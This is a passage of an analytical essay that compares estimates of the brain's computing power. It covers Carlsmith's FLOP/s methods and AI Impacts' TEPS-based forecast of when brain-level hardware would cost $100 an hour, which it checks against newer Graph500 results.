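Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) gives a separate estimate of the computing power required for each level of detail. The computing power required is roughly the number of parts the simulation tracks, times the operations needed to update each part, times the updates per second. Simulating the brain in finer detail can raise all three numbers.

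At the level of a *spiking neural network*, the program tracks when each neuron fires and how strong each synapse is. It treats the inside of a neuron as a simple rule for when to fire. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that this would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the figure doesn't fit the method they used elsewhere, since 10¹⁵ parts, each needing ten operations per update and updated 1,000 times a second, would take 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

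Simulating a brain at the level of *electrophysiology* takes 10²² FLOP/s. The voltage inside a neuron differs from place to place, so the program divides the cell's branches into short compartments and tracks the channels and currents in each one. Izhikevich estimated that the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the classic set of equations for this, takes 120 operations to simulate one compartment for 0.1 milliseconds, or 1.2 million FLOP/s. At that rate, 10²² FLOP/s would be enough for about 80,000 compartments per neuron.

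The *metabolome* level, at 10²⁵ FLOP/s, adds the concentrations of small molecules in each compartment and the reactions between them. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a far more detailed level, which simulates the random behaviour of single molecules, would need 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary detail to lie somewhere between spiking networks and the metabolome. Given the workshop's subject, they were hardly a neutral sample. The FLOP/s figures estimate the computing power required at each level of detail, but they don't show which level a working mind needs.

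### Counting spikes, line by line

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to do any mental task a human brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. He puts most weight on the "mechanistic" method, which estimates how much computation is needed to model the brain's signals. A process inside a cell can only affect the brain's performance if it changes the signals the cell sends to others, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

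| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second arriving at each | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes arriving at all synapses, per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOPs per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The number of synapses comes from about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each.

The firing rate is much lower than the 100 or 200 a second in several older estimates. Neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for them all to do so. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated the average for the cortex at 0.16. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. If the true average were 10 spikes per second, the high-end total would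 rise to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

The low figure of one FLOP per spike covers adding the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's running total. No multiplication is needed, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The high figure allows for modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated takes 40 FLOPs, and leaves some room for other complications.

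These are low-precision operations. One study found that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. A supercomputer's Linpack score counts 64-bit operations, so it isn't comparable to his totals.

Taking the middle of each range gives

3 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOPs ≈ 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

The sum counts no FLOP for a synapse while no spike is arriving, but many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps and one FLOP per update, that takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as updating synapses only when spikes arrive. Carlsmith regards the extra work as an engineering problem, since the brain's task doesn't require it. That is reasonable for an estimate of what would be enough in principle, and some newer chip designs aim to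 avoid the extra work. But a chip that can skip no more than half of its multiplications would still do at least 500 times as much work as updating only when spikes arrive.

### Firing, learning and other signals

A model must also compute when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but most models update every neuron at every time step, so this takes a similar amount of computation to simulating the synapses.

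| Model of a neuron | FLOPs per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, as in AI networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 1 ms | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith suspects that the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, and uses it for his upper figure. Simpler models have predicted the spikes of real neurons fairly well. But most tests of these models used cells in a dish, and researchers often injected current directly into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the branching dendrites.

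The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the brain learns. A Hebbian rule, which adjusts a synapse according to the firing on either side of it, takes perhaps three to five FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train AI networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Several experts were comfortable with 1 to 100 FLOPs per arriving spike, which would leave the range unchanged. But simple learning rules tend to overwrite old memories with new ones. A model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi reduces this problem by giving each synapse several interacting variables. Carlsmith very roughly estimates that it takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one variable per synapse.

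Carlsmith doubts that the brain's other ways of signalling add much to the FLOP/s needed. Neuropeptides, molecules that spread through the tissue and affect many cells at once, are slow, and it may take about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons but use far less energy. He is less sure about electrical synapses, the direct contacts between cells. They pass signals continuously, so a model might have to update them every millisecond. They would then need as much computation as ordinary synapses even if they were 1,000 times rarer. He leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor.

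### How complicated is one neuron?

The strongest evidence for a much higher total concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. In a study posted as a preprint in 2019 and published in a journal in 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a single neuron from the cortex. They fed the model random patterns of synaptic input and trained the networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond.

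A network needed seven layers to match the neuron model well. When the researchers removed the model's NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. An NMDA receptor's effect depends on the voltage around it, so inputs that arrive close together on a branch of the neuron can strengthen one another.

Carlsmith calculated that the large network performs about ten million multiplications and as many additions for each simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of 10¹¹ neurons would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times the middle estimate of 10¹⁵.

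The result shows that a realistic neuron model is hard to imitate, but there are good reasons not to multiply the figure by the number of neurons in the whole brain. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and the most common type there has comparatively few synapses. Applying the figure only to the roughly 16 billion neurons of the cortex would give 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The researchers also expected that a smaller network might work, and presented theirs as an upper bound. Finally, a system that takes a big network to predict can't necessarily do everything the network can. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which can't do a supercomputer's work even though it takes a supercomputer to predict.

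Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the funder of Carlsmith's report, suggested a reason why dendrites might take little computation to model. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one non-linear step, such as ignoring any total below a threshold. If an addition takes one FLOP and a non-linear step takes ten, the neuron needs 1,010 FLOPs. If ten branches instead each add up 100 inputs and apply their own non-linear step before the cell body combines the results in the same way, the total rises only to 1,120. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more non-linear steps than inputs, which caps the increase at about elevenfold.

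This argument assumes that the program processes every input at every time step. If it processes only the spikes that arrive, a neuron with 1,000 inputs that each spike once per second needs about one addition per millisecond. Ten non-linear steps per millisecond would then take 100 times as much computation as the additions. So the argument supports the low totals only if a program can also avoid computing the branches at every step, which Carlsmith thinks may be possible.

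### Comparing parts of the brain with programs

The "functional" method avoids these questions by looking at what a piece of the brain achieves. Moravec used it when he scaled up from the retina. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict when the retina's output cells fire. One of these networks needs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for 2,500 cells, or roughly 10⁷ per cell, compared with 1,000 per cell from Moravec's figure.

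For a million output cells, the new network implies 10¹³ FLOP/s, and a similar one implies 10¹⁴. The brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times the size of the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, volume, energy or synapses. Multiplying these ranges gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The same multipliers applied to Moravec's estimate for the retina give 10¹² to 10¹⁵.

Much of this gap may exist because the estimates are for different tasks. Moravec's programs find edges and motion, while the networks have to reproduce the cells' spikes. The network figure also depends heavily on how many cells each network predicts. Most of the computation happens in layers that all the cells share, so the computation per cell would be about 200 times higher if the same network predicted only ten or so cells, as in a typical experiment.

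Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOPs per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He multiplied this by 100 because image classifiers in 2020 still made mistakes that people don't. For his middle estimate, he assumed that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, and other assumptions give estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He compares choosing the percentage to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and admits that he made up some of the inputs.

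The engineer Eric Drexler reached lower figures in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by comparing several AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar work. Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which transcribes speech about as accurately as people do, needs about 10⁹ FLOP/s. If the same task takes at least 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain would need no more than 10¹² FLOP/s. Google's translation system needs about 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate a sentence every second. If translation takes 1% of the brain, the figure for the whole brain is 10¹³ FLOP/s. Drexler concluded that a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

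Drexler's conclusion can hold even if his percentages are far off. The speech comparison would imply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s only if recognising speech occupied a millionth of the brain, or about 86,000 neurons. It is less clear that the program and the brain are doing the same task. A person listening to speech also works out what the speaker means and remembers some of it, and a transcription program does neither. If those activities use most of the neurons involved, the program does the work of a much smaller part of the brain than he assumed.

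### Physical limits and communication

Carlsmith's "limit" method looks for a ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information must release a minimum amount of energy as heat. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

If matching the brain takes at most one FLOP for each bit it erases, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough. An ordinary 8-bit operation takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least eight bits, which lowers the upper bound to about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Existing digital circuits erase around 500 bits per 8-bit multiplication, and at that rate the upper bound is about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

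Physics alone doesn't rule out a higher requirement, because a machine can in principle compute without erasing anything. But the brain would have to be extremely efficient to exploit this, and a single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked thought the ceiling would hold, although Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, thought it possible that some processes in the brain come close to the physical limit. The ceiling also doesn't conflict with figures such as 10²⁵, which are for simulating a brain rather than matching it.

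The "communication" method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information. Christiano roughly estimated that neurons exchange 10¹¹ bytes per second with their neighbours and 10⁹ across longer distances. Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, moves 10¹² bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips. If the brain's ratio of communication to arithmetic is similar to the V100's, matching the brain would take no more than the chip's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

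The same reasoning gives a very different answer if it starts from memory. At one byte per synapse, the brain holds 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes, which would fill 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Together those chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The method's result depends on which resource the analyst compares first. Carlsmith, who hadn't checked the communication estimates, gave the method little weight.

AI Impacts made a similar argument using traversed edges per second (TEPS). It found a ratio of about 600 FLOP/s per TEPS across eight supercomputers, and used it to convert its TEPS estimate for the brain to 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The ratio has not stayed near 600. Dividing Linpack scores by the June 2025 Graph500 scores gives about 2,200 FLOP/s per TEPS for Fugaku and 46,000 for Frontier.

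### Is 10¹⁵ enough?

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He found the reasons for going below the mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ more convincing than those for going above it. For example, groups of thousands of neurons often behave as if about ten variables controlled them all, so a model may not need to simulate each cell.

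A single Nvidia B200 now exceeds Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but reaching it in 64-bit arithmetic takes at least 26 of the chips. Neither comparison shows that the hardware could do a brain's work, because the figure leaves out memory and data movement.

The experts disagreed most about where the burden of proof lies. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, thought very simple models of neurons are adequate. Others pointed to the complexity of the cell and wanted evidence before leaving anything out. Erik De Schutter argued that evolution works by adding complexity, and that many of the field's simplifications have no solid scientific basis. Eric Jonas thought dendrites could conceivably add one to five orders of magnitude to the FLOP/s required. Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may learn by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses.

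A small worm, *C. elegans*, shows why the dispute is hard to settle. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet in 2020 Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm, said that no model captured even half of its behaviour. Researchers lacked data on what the cells do, not computing power, since Hodgkin–Huxley models of all 302 neurons would need less than 10⁹ FLOP/s. Nobody can test which details can be left out until someone successfully simulates a complete nervous system.

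Carlsmith is a philosopher by training and didn't try to survey a representative group of experts. He thought his way of finding experts probably favoured those sympathetic to lower figures. His figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is best read as an outsider's careful but uncertain estimate.

### The brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic

A reader of AI Impacts' page objected that FLOP/s is a meaningless measure for a brain, because the unit is undefined until someone specifies the precision and the brain has no floating-point circuits. The reader also pointed out that the computing power needed to imitate a system can be a terrible guide to how much computing the system does. Emulating a few large molecules and their surroundings in real time takes a powerful computer, while an old, cheap processor can perfectly emulate the Zilog Z80, a simple early microprocessor that does far more useful computing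 than the molecules.

Carlsmith replies that his estimates don't require the brain to do anything resembling a FLOP. He assumes only that a computer with enough FLOP/s could perform the same tasks, just as enough bricks could do the job of a steel bridge. He also answers the point about precision, at least for synapses, by suggesting 8 bits.

The reply supports the claim that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, but not the common statement that the brain "runs at" 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith doesn't defend. He found several possible meanings for that statement, and none of them gives a single number without problems.

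One test he considers is whether a definition gives the right answer for a machine whose speed is already known. Counting events in the smallest visible parts fails this test. A V100 chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. An analyst who didn't understand the chip, and allowed one FLOP per transistor per cycle, would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip's real peak is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting spikes at synapses could overshoot in the same way, or it could fall short if the model leaves out something inside the cell that the brain relies on.

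## How many traversed edges per second does a brain perform?

A brain is already a graph, with neurons as vertices and synapses as edges. In 2015 AI Impacts proposed counting each spike that arrives at a synapse as one traversed edge. The brain's score is then

TEPS = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse

AI Impacts multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second to get 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, or 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS. Most of this 36-fold range comes from the firing rate, which varies twentyfold, while the number of synapses varies by less than a factor of two.

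The best machine at the time was Sequoia, with 23,751 GTEPS. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace 2015) concluded that the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as Sequoia.

Carlsmith's estimate in FLOP/s starts with the same multiplication, then multiplies the result by the number of FLOPs per spike. A TEPS estimate omits the last step, so it doesn't depend on how much arithmetic a spike is equivalent to, but it assumes that following one edge in a computer is equivalent to one spike.

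### Why measure communication?

One reason AI Impacts gave for using TEPS is that large computers spend much of their time and money on moving data, and the problem grows with the size of the machine. If every pair of processors had its own link, 10 processors would need 45 links and 20 would need 190. Real networks use fewer links, but their cost still tends to grow faster than the number of processors. The brain is also a large network, and it spends a substantial share of its resources on carrying signals. AI Impacts inferred that communication probably limits the brain too, but granted that a computer of a different design might have a different bottleneck.

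The brain's communication is also easier to count than its computation. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance messages, and neuroscientists know roughly how many there are. It is much less clear how many operations the brain performs, because nobody knows in any detail how it represents its computations.

AI Impacts also expected special-purpose hardware to improve communication less than it improves arithmetic, which would make forecasts based on ordinary computers less likely to be too late. It hadn't investigated this, but Graph500's energy list gives the idea some support. ENIAD, a University of Pennsylvania machine whose chips can be rewired for a particular task, scores 436 GTEPS at scale 30 on 212 watts. A newer 64-core prototype in Tianjin scores 1,055 GTEPS at the same scale on 167 watts. Specialised circuits helped arithmetic much more on Nvidia's A100, which is 16 times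 faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones.

The last reason was that a TEPS estimate would be relatively independent of earlier ones. That is true of Moravec's, which started from the retina, but less so of Kurzweil's 2001 estimate, which also multiplied connections by signals per second. AI Impacts assumed about two to three times as many connections as Kurzweil, but firing rates 100 to 2,000 times lower than his 200 signals a second. The TEPS estimate adds a different way of measuring computer performance.

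### Is one spike worth one edge?

One of the people behind the estimate expected any difference in information between a spike and a traversed edge to change the estimate by less than about a factor of two. More precise timing adds little information to a spike. If a spike can arrive in any of 1,000 one-millisecond slots, its timing carries about 10 bits, and doubling the number of slots adds only one more. A computer may well have to move more bits than that, since it takes 37 to specify one of 10¹¹ neurons. The brain doesn't need to send an address, because the axon already leads to the receiving neurons.

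A more serious difference is that the benchmark counts edges that the program skips, while the brain's count includes only spikes that arrive, all of which a simulation would have to process. A search tree needs only one edge for each vertex it reaches, and the benchmark's graphs have 16 edges per vertex, so an ideal program could check about one edge in 16 and get credit for all of them. Real programs check more, but if a score did overstate a machine's work sixteenfold, a forecast that assumes tenfold growth every four years would put the crossing date almost five years too early.

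The problem would be worse on a graph shaped like the brain. The brain has 10¹¹ neurons and 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, or 1,800 to 3,200 edges per vertex, and an ideal search could skip all but one of the edges per vertex. A machine could therefore get a very high TEPS score on a map of the brain while doing a tiny fraction of the work needed to simulate the brain.

The benchmark also measures a computer running at full speed, while the brain's score is based on its average traffic. If every synapse carried 200 signals a second, the maximum that Kurzweil assumed, the brain would score 3.6 to 6.4 × 10¹⁶ TEPS. The average is the more sensible figure for a simulation, though a machine running one in real time would also have to handle moments when many neurons fire together. The computer is more capable in one respect, since it can load any graph that fits in its memory, whereas nobody knows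 how to use a brain to search a graph other than its own.

AI Impacts suggested reading its figure as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain's connections and firing. That is reasonable, but comparing the figure with a machine's score makes the machine look closer to the brain than it is, because the brain's figure leaves out some of the traffic a simulation would need and the machine's score includes edges the machine never traversed.

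### Firing rates

Nobody had measured how often an average synapse carries a spike, so AI Impacts used the average rate at which neurons fire. The two rates can differ if neurons that fire often have more or fewer synapses than those that fire rarely.

Suppose one neuron in ten fires five times a second and the others fire once every ten seconds. The average neuron then fires 0.59 times a second. If all neurons have the same number of outgoing synapses, the average synapse also carries 0.59 spikes a second. But if the busy neurons have three times as many outgoing synapses as the others, the average synapse carries 1.33 spikes a second, and the brain's TEPS score more than doubles.

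The brain's most numerous neurons, which are in the cerebellum, have comparatively few synapses each. Averaging firing rates over neurons therefore gives these cells more weight than averaging over synapses would. Whether this makes the estimate too high or too low depends on whether they fire more or less often than other neurons.

The top of AI Impacts' range is also hard to reconcile with the brain's energy supply. It assumes 2 spikes a second, but Peter Lennie calculated that the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain even 1.8. If his cortex average of 0.16 held for the whole brain, the brain's score would be 3 to 5 × 10¹³ TEPS, one to two times Sequoia's. Other measurements suggest higher rates, so Lennie's estimates don't rule out the upper half of the range, but they are a reason to give that half less weight.

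### Does the shape of the graph matter?

The largest benchmark graph in 2014 had about 2.2 × 10¹² vertices, roughly twenty times the number of neurons in the brain. Its vertices had an average of 32 links each, compared with 3,600 to 6,400 for a neuron, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses.

AI Impacts argued that these differences matter less than they seem to. If ten vertices have ten links each, joining them in a chain uses 18 of their 100 link ends. The group then behaves much like a single vertex with the remaining 82 links. On this view, the total number of edges and how often signals cross them matter most. AI Impacts guessed that the work grows in proportion to edges × log(edges), because specifying an edge takes slightly more information in a larger graph.

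By that rule, a graph the size of the brain should take only slightly longer per edge to search than the one in NVIDIA's record run of November 2025. That graph had 35 trillion edges. The brain has five to nine times as many, but the logarithm of the number of edges is only 5 to 7% higher.

Some benchmark results fit the rule well. Polymer2, a 56-core machine in Shanghai, scores 356 GTEPS at scale 29 and 350 at scale 30 on the Graph500 list, a drop of less than 2% for a graph twice as large. But the rule fails badly when a graph outgrows a machine's fastest memory. The score of the IBM computer with a P100 chip fell by four-fifths when the graph became 16 times larger, while under the rule it would have fallen by about 12%. So AI Impacts' assumption is fairly safe only if the forecaster uses scores from machines that searched graphs nearly as large as the brain.

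The brain could be easier for a computer to handle than a benchmark graph because of how its neurons are connected. The benchmark places its edges at random. If the brain's connections are more local, a program could keep neighbouring neurons on the same processor and send fewer messages over the network. AI Impacts hadn't compared the two patterns in any depth.

### Traffic inside the neuron

The estimate excludes signals that stay within a cell. AI Impacts defended this by arguing that essentially all long-distance communication is between neurons, and that long distances make communication resource-intensive.

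Counting signals inside neurons could greatly raise the total. A detailed simulation might divide each neuron into 80,000 compartments and pass each compartment's voltage to its neighbour every 0.1 milliseconds. If each exchange counted as a traversed edge, 10¹¹ neurons would perform 8 × 10¹⁹ TEPS, more than 100,000 times AI Impacts' upper figure.

But a computer could keep all the compartments of one neuron close together in memory, so each exchange between them would take far fewer resources than a message to another processor. Adding the two kinds of traffic together would make TEPS a poor measure of what the network has to do, so AI Impacts was probably right to leave internal traffic out. However, its figure therefore can't help anyone decide whether a simulation needs that much detail, a question that accounts for much of the disagreement about the brain's score in FLOP/s.

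### From TEPS to FLOP/s

AI Impacts converted its estimate to FLOP/s with a ratio from its own *The cost of TEPS*, which divided the Graph500 scores of the top eight machines by their Linpack scores. The average was 1.7 GTEPS per teraflop/s (10¹² FLOP/s), or about 600 FLOP/s per TEPS, but AI Impacts used the median, 1.9.

The eight ratios were close together, but several came from different-sized versions of one design, IBM's BlueGene/Q, which dominated the top of the list. AI Impacts also reduced the Linpack scores of machines that had used only some of their cores for the graph search. This correction was sensible, but it was large for China's Tianhe-2, which had used 6% of its cores. As a rough check on a smaller machine, AI Impacts cited a graphics processor with about 10⁹ TEPS and 10¹² FLOP/s, a ratio of 1 GTEPS per TFLOP/s.

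The table repeats the calculation with newer scores. Fugaku's Linpack score of 442 petaflop/s comes from TOP500's *RIKEN Center for Computational Science*, and its latest graph score comes from Fujitsu's *Supercomputer Fugaku retains first place worldwide in Graph500 rankings* (2025). 赵 (2026) reported in *灵晟”超算蝉联全球超算双第一* that Aurora had a Linpack score of 1,012 petaflop/s and Frontier 1,353 petaflop/s on the November 2026 list.

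| Machines and date of graph score | GTEPS per teraflop/s | Brain's score in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Top eight, 2014 | 1.9 | 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Fugaku, November 2020 | 0.23 | 8 × 10¹⁶ to 2.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Fugaku, June 2025 | 0.46 | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Aurora, June 2025 | 0.07 | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ to 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Frontier, June 2025 | 0.02 | 8 × 10¹⁷ to 2.9 × 10¹⁹ |

Every row uses the same TEPS range for the brain, which spans a factor of 36 because of uncertainty about synapses and firing rates. The choice of machine adds a factor of almost 90 between the first row and the last. At tenfold growth every four years, that choice alone shifts the forecast date for matching the brain by nearly eight years.

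Fugaku has the same Linpack score in both rows, but its graph score doubled between 2020 and 2025, on slightly fewer nodes. As a result, the converted estimate of the brain's computing power in 2025 is half the 2020 estimate.

Correcting for unused hardware doesn't restore the old ratio. Fugaku used 96% of its nodes for the 2025 search, so AI Impacts' adjustment would raise its ratio only from 0.46 to 0.48. Frontier's ratio is harder to correct. Graph500 lists its run with 944 cores per node, which evidently includes the GPUs, but the program originated on Fugaku and may have left them idle. If it did, the published core count overstates the hardware used, and a better program could greatly raise Frontier's TEPS score, which would lower the converted brain figure.

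Even a stable ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS wouldn't show how much arithmetic a brain needs. If Fugaku's makers had doubled its arithmetic circuits and left its memory and network alone, its Linpack score might have doubled while its TEPS score stayed the same. Using Fugaku's ratio to convert the brain's TEPS to FLOP/s would then have given twice the estimate for the same brain.

The calculation gives the Linpack score of a machine enlarged until its TEPS score matches the brain's. About 22 Frontiers would match the upper figure of 640,000 GTEPS, if TEPS added up perfectly across machines, and their combined Linpack score would be 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Most of that arithmetic capacity might go unused. The figure describes the brain only if the brain has the same balance of communication and arithmetic as Frontier. AI Impacts said it hadn't investigated whether brains and computers have similar ratios.

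The estimate also depends on number format. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts page suggested that the brain may be closer to an 8-bit processor than to a 64-bit one, and that the difference would be huge. Using Frontier's HPL-MxP score for the conversion, which counts mostly low-precision arithmetic, would raise the brain's upper figure again, from 2.9 × 10¹⁹ to about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. This is odd, because calculations with shorter numbers should require fewer computing resources.

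### The forecast of $100 an hour

AI Impacts used its TEPS estimate to forecast when brain-level hardware would cost less than $100 an hour, roughly what a well-paid worker costs. It started with Sequoia, on which the Livermore laboratory had spent about $250 million, or $5,704 an hour over an assumed life of five years. Electricity at a cheap rate of five cents per kilowatt-hour added $394 an hour. Dividing the total by 23,751 GTEPS gives $0.26 an hour for each GTEPS.

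At that price, the brain's 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, so the price had to fall by a factor of 47 to 1,700. AI Impacts assumed that TEPS per dollar grew tenfold every four years:

4 × log₁₀(47) ≈ 6.7 years  
4 × log₁₀(1,700) ≈ 12.9 years

AI Impacts and Grace both rounded the forecast to seven to fourteen years, or 2022 to 2029. Grace noted that this was later than the dates implied by the older brain estimates. By Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures, brain-level hardware either already cost $100 an hour or would within about four years.

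The starting price was uncertain, but this had little effect on the forecast. AI Impacts found prices for only five of the top eight machines, mostly from second-hand sources. Mira, a smaller BlueGene/Q, cost $0.09 per GTEPS-hour, based on a price projected before its purchase. Using Mira instead of Sequoia would have brought the forecast forward by less than two years. None of these prices included staff, buildings or software, so the full cost of running the machines was higher.

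The growth rate was the weaker assumption. Graph500 was about four years old and showed no usable trend. Its top score had risen by 3.5 orders of magnitude in two years, partly because owners were testing existing machines for the first time and probably also because their programs were improving, and had then leveled off. AI Impacts therefore used the growth rate of FLOP/s per dollar, reasoning that the ratio between TEPS and FLOP/s was roughly constant. The newer scores suggest that the ratio wasn't constant. That rate was optimistic even for FLOP/s, since AI Impacts later found that the cheapest hardware had improved at a rate of only tenfold every 10 to 16 years between 2011 and 2017. At that pace, the wait would have been 17 to 52 years.

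### Pricing the record run

By November 2025, ten and a half years after the forecast, tenfold growth every four years should have made TEPS about 420 times cheaper, bringing the price of a GTEPS-hour down to 0.06 cents. NVIDIA's record run that month reached 410,000 GTEPS on 8,192 H100s, or about 50 GTEPS per chip. For the forecast to be on schedule, an H100 would have to cost about three cents an hour, including electricity.

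NVIDIA didn't publish the cost of the run, but the $100 target limits what the chips can cost. Matching the brain's lower figure takes 360 H100s, so each can cost at most 28 cents an hour. Matching the upper figure takes about 12,800, so each would have to cost less than a cent an hour.

Suppose each chip, with its share of the server and network, uses one kilowatt. At AI Impacts' electricity price, that costs five cents an hour. With hardware costs spread over five years, reaching the lower figure then costs less than $100 an hour only if each chip and its share of the other hardware cost no more than $10,000. Reaching the upper figure would cost more than $100 an hour even if the hardware were free, because the electricity for 12,800 chips costs $640 an hour.

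A purchase price of $30,000 per chip, chosen only as an illustration, gives these results:

| | Sequoia, as priced in 2015 | H100 run, at $30,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one GTEPS-hour | $0.26 | $0.015 |
| Brain's lower figure, per hour | $4,700 | $260 |
| Brain's upper figure, per hour | $170,000 | $9,400 |

On these assumptions, the price of TEPS fell by a factor of about 18 in ten and a half years, or a factor of ten every 8.4 years. If the price kept falling at that rate, the lower figure would reach $100 an hour in 2029 instead of 2022, and the upper figure in 2042 instead of 2028 or 2029. Halving the assumed price of the chip to $15,000 would still leave the lower figure at about $140 an hour.

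So the early end of the forecast was probably too optimistic by several years. The late end isn't due yet, but on the same assumptions, meeting it would require costs to fall roughly ninetyfold within about three years of the record run. Better software could provide part of that reduction. The K computer scored 19,585 GTEPS when AI Impacts priced it, and Graph500 later listed it at 31,302 on the same hardware, which cut the cost of a GTEPS-hour from $1.20 to $0.75.

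Machines have done better on raw speed. The H100 cluster scores 23 times the brain's lower figure and almost two-thirds of the upper one, but it searched a graph with at most a fifth as many edges as the brain, and its score includes any edges the program skipped. 赵 places LineShine in the leading group on Graph500 in November 2026 but doesn't give its score.

### The forecast on small graphs

Supercomputers might not be the cheapest source of TEPS, so AI Impacts also checked the price of an iPad 3. The iPad cost $350 and scored 0.0304 GTEPS, which over five years comes to $0.26 per GTEPS-hour, the same as for the supercomputers. AI Impacts took this as a sign that prices probably didn't vary much between small and large machines.

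The match looks more like a coincidence. A Sony Xperia Z1 phone on Graph500's energy list scores 1.03 GTEPS on a graph with only about 17 million edges, 34 times the iPad's score. If the phone cost the same as the iPad, a GTEPS-hour on it would cost less than a cent.

Modern single computers make the forecast look far too cautious. Tianhe-HNU scores 1,845 GTEPS at scale 26, so ten of them match the brain's lower figure and 347 match the upper one. Each uses 83 watts, so electricity costs almost nothing. Over five years, ten would cost less than $100 an hour even at $400,000 each. For 347 to stay under $100 an hour, each would have to cost no more than about $12,000, which may be too little for a machine with 3 terabytes of memory. But at $120,000 each, 347 would cost about $950 an hour, a tenth of the H100 figure.

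But each Tianhe-HNU searched a graph with about 1.1 billion edges. Ten such graphs together have less than one sixteen-thousandth as many edges as the brain has synapses. Each machine has enough memory for a much larger graph, but its score would probably fall on one. The ten machines also never exchange messages, because each searches its own graph. Yet AI Impacts chose TEPS because communication between processors takes so many resources in a machine the size of a brain.

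## What do memory, bandwidth, energy and synaptic operations show?

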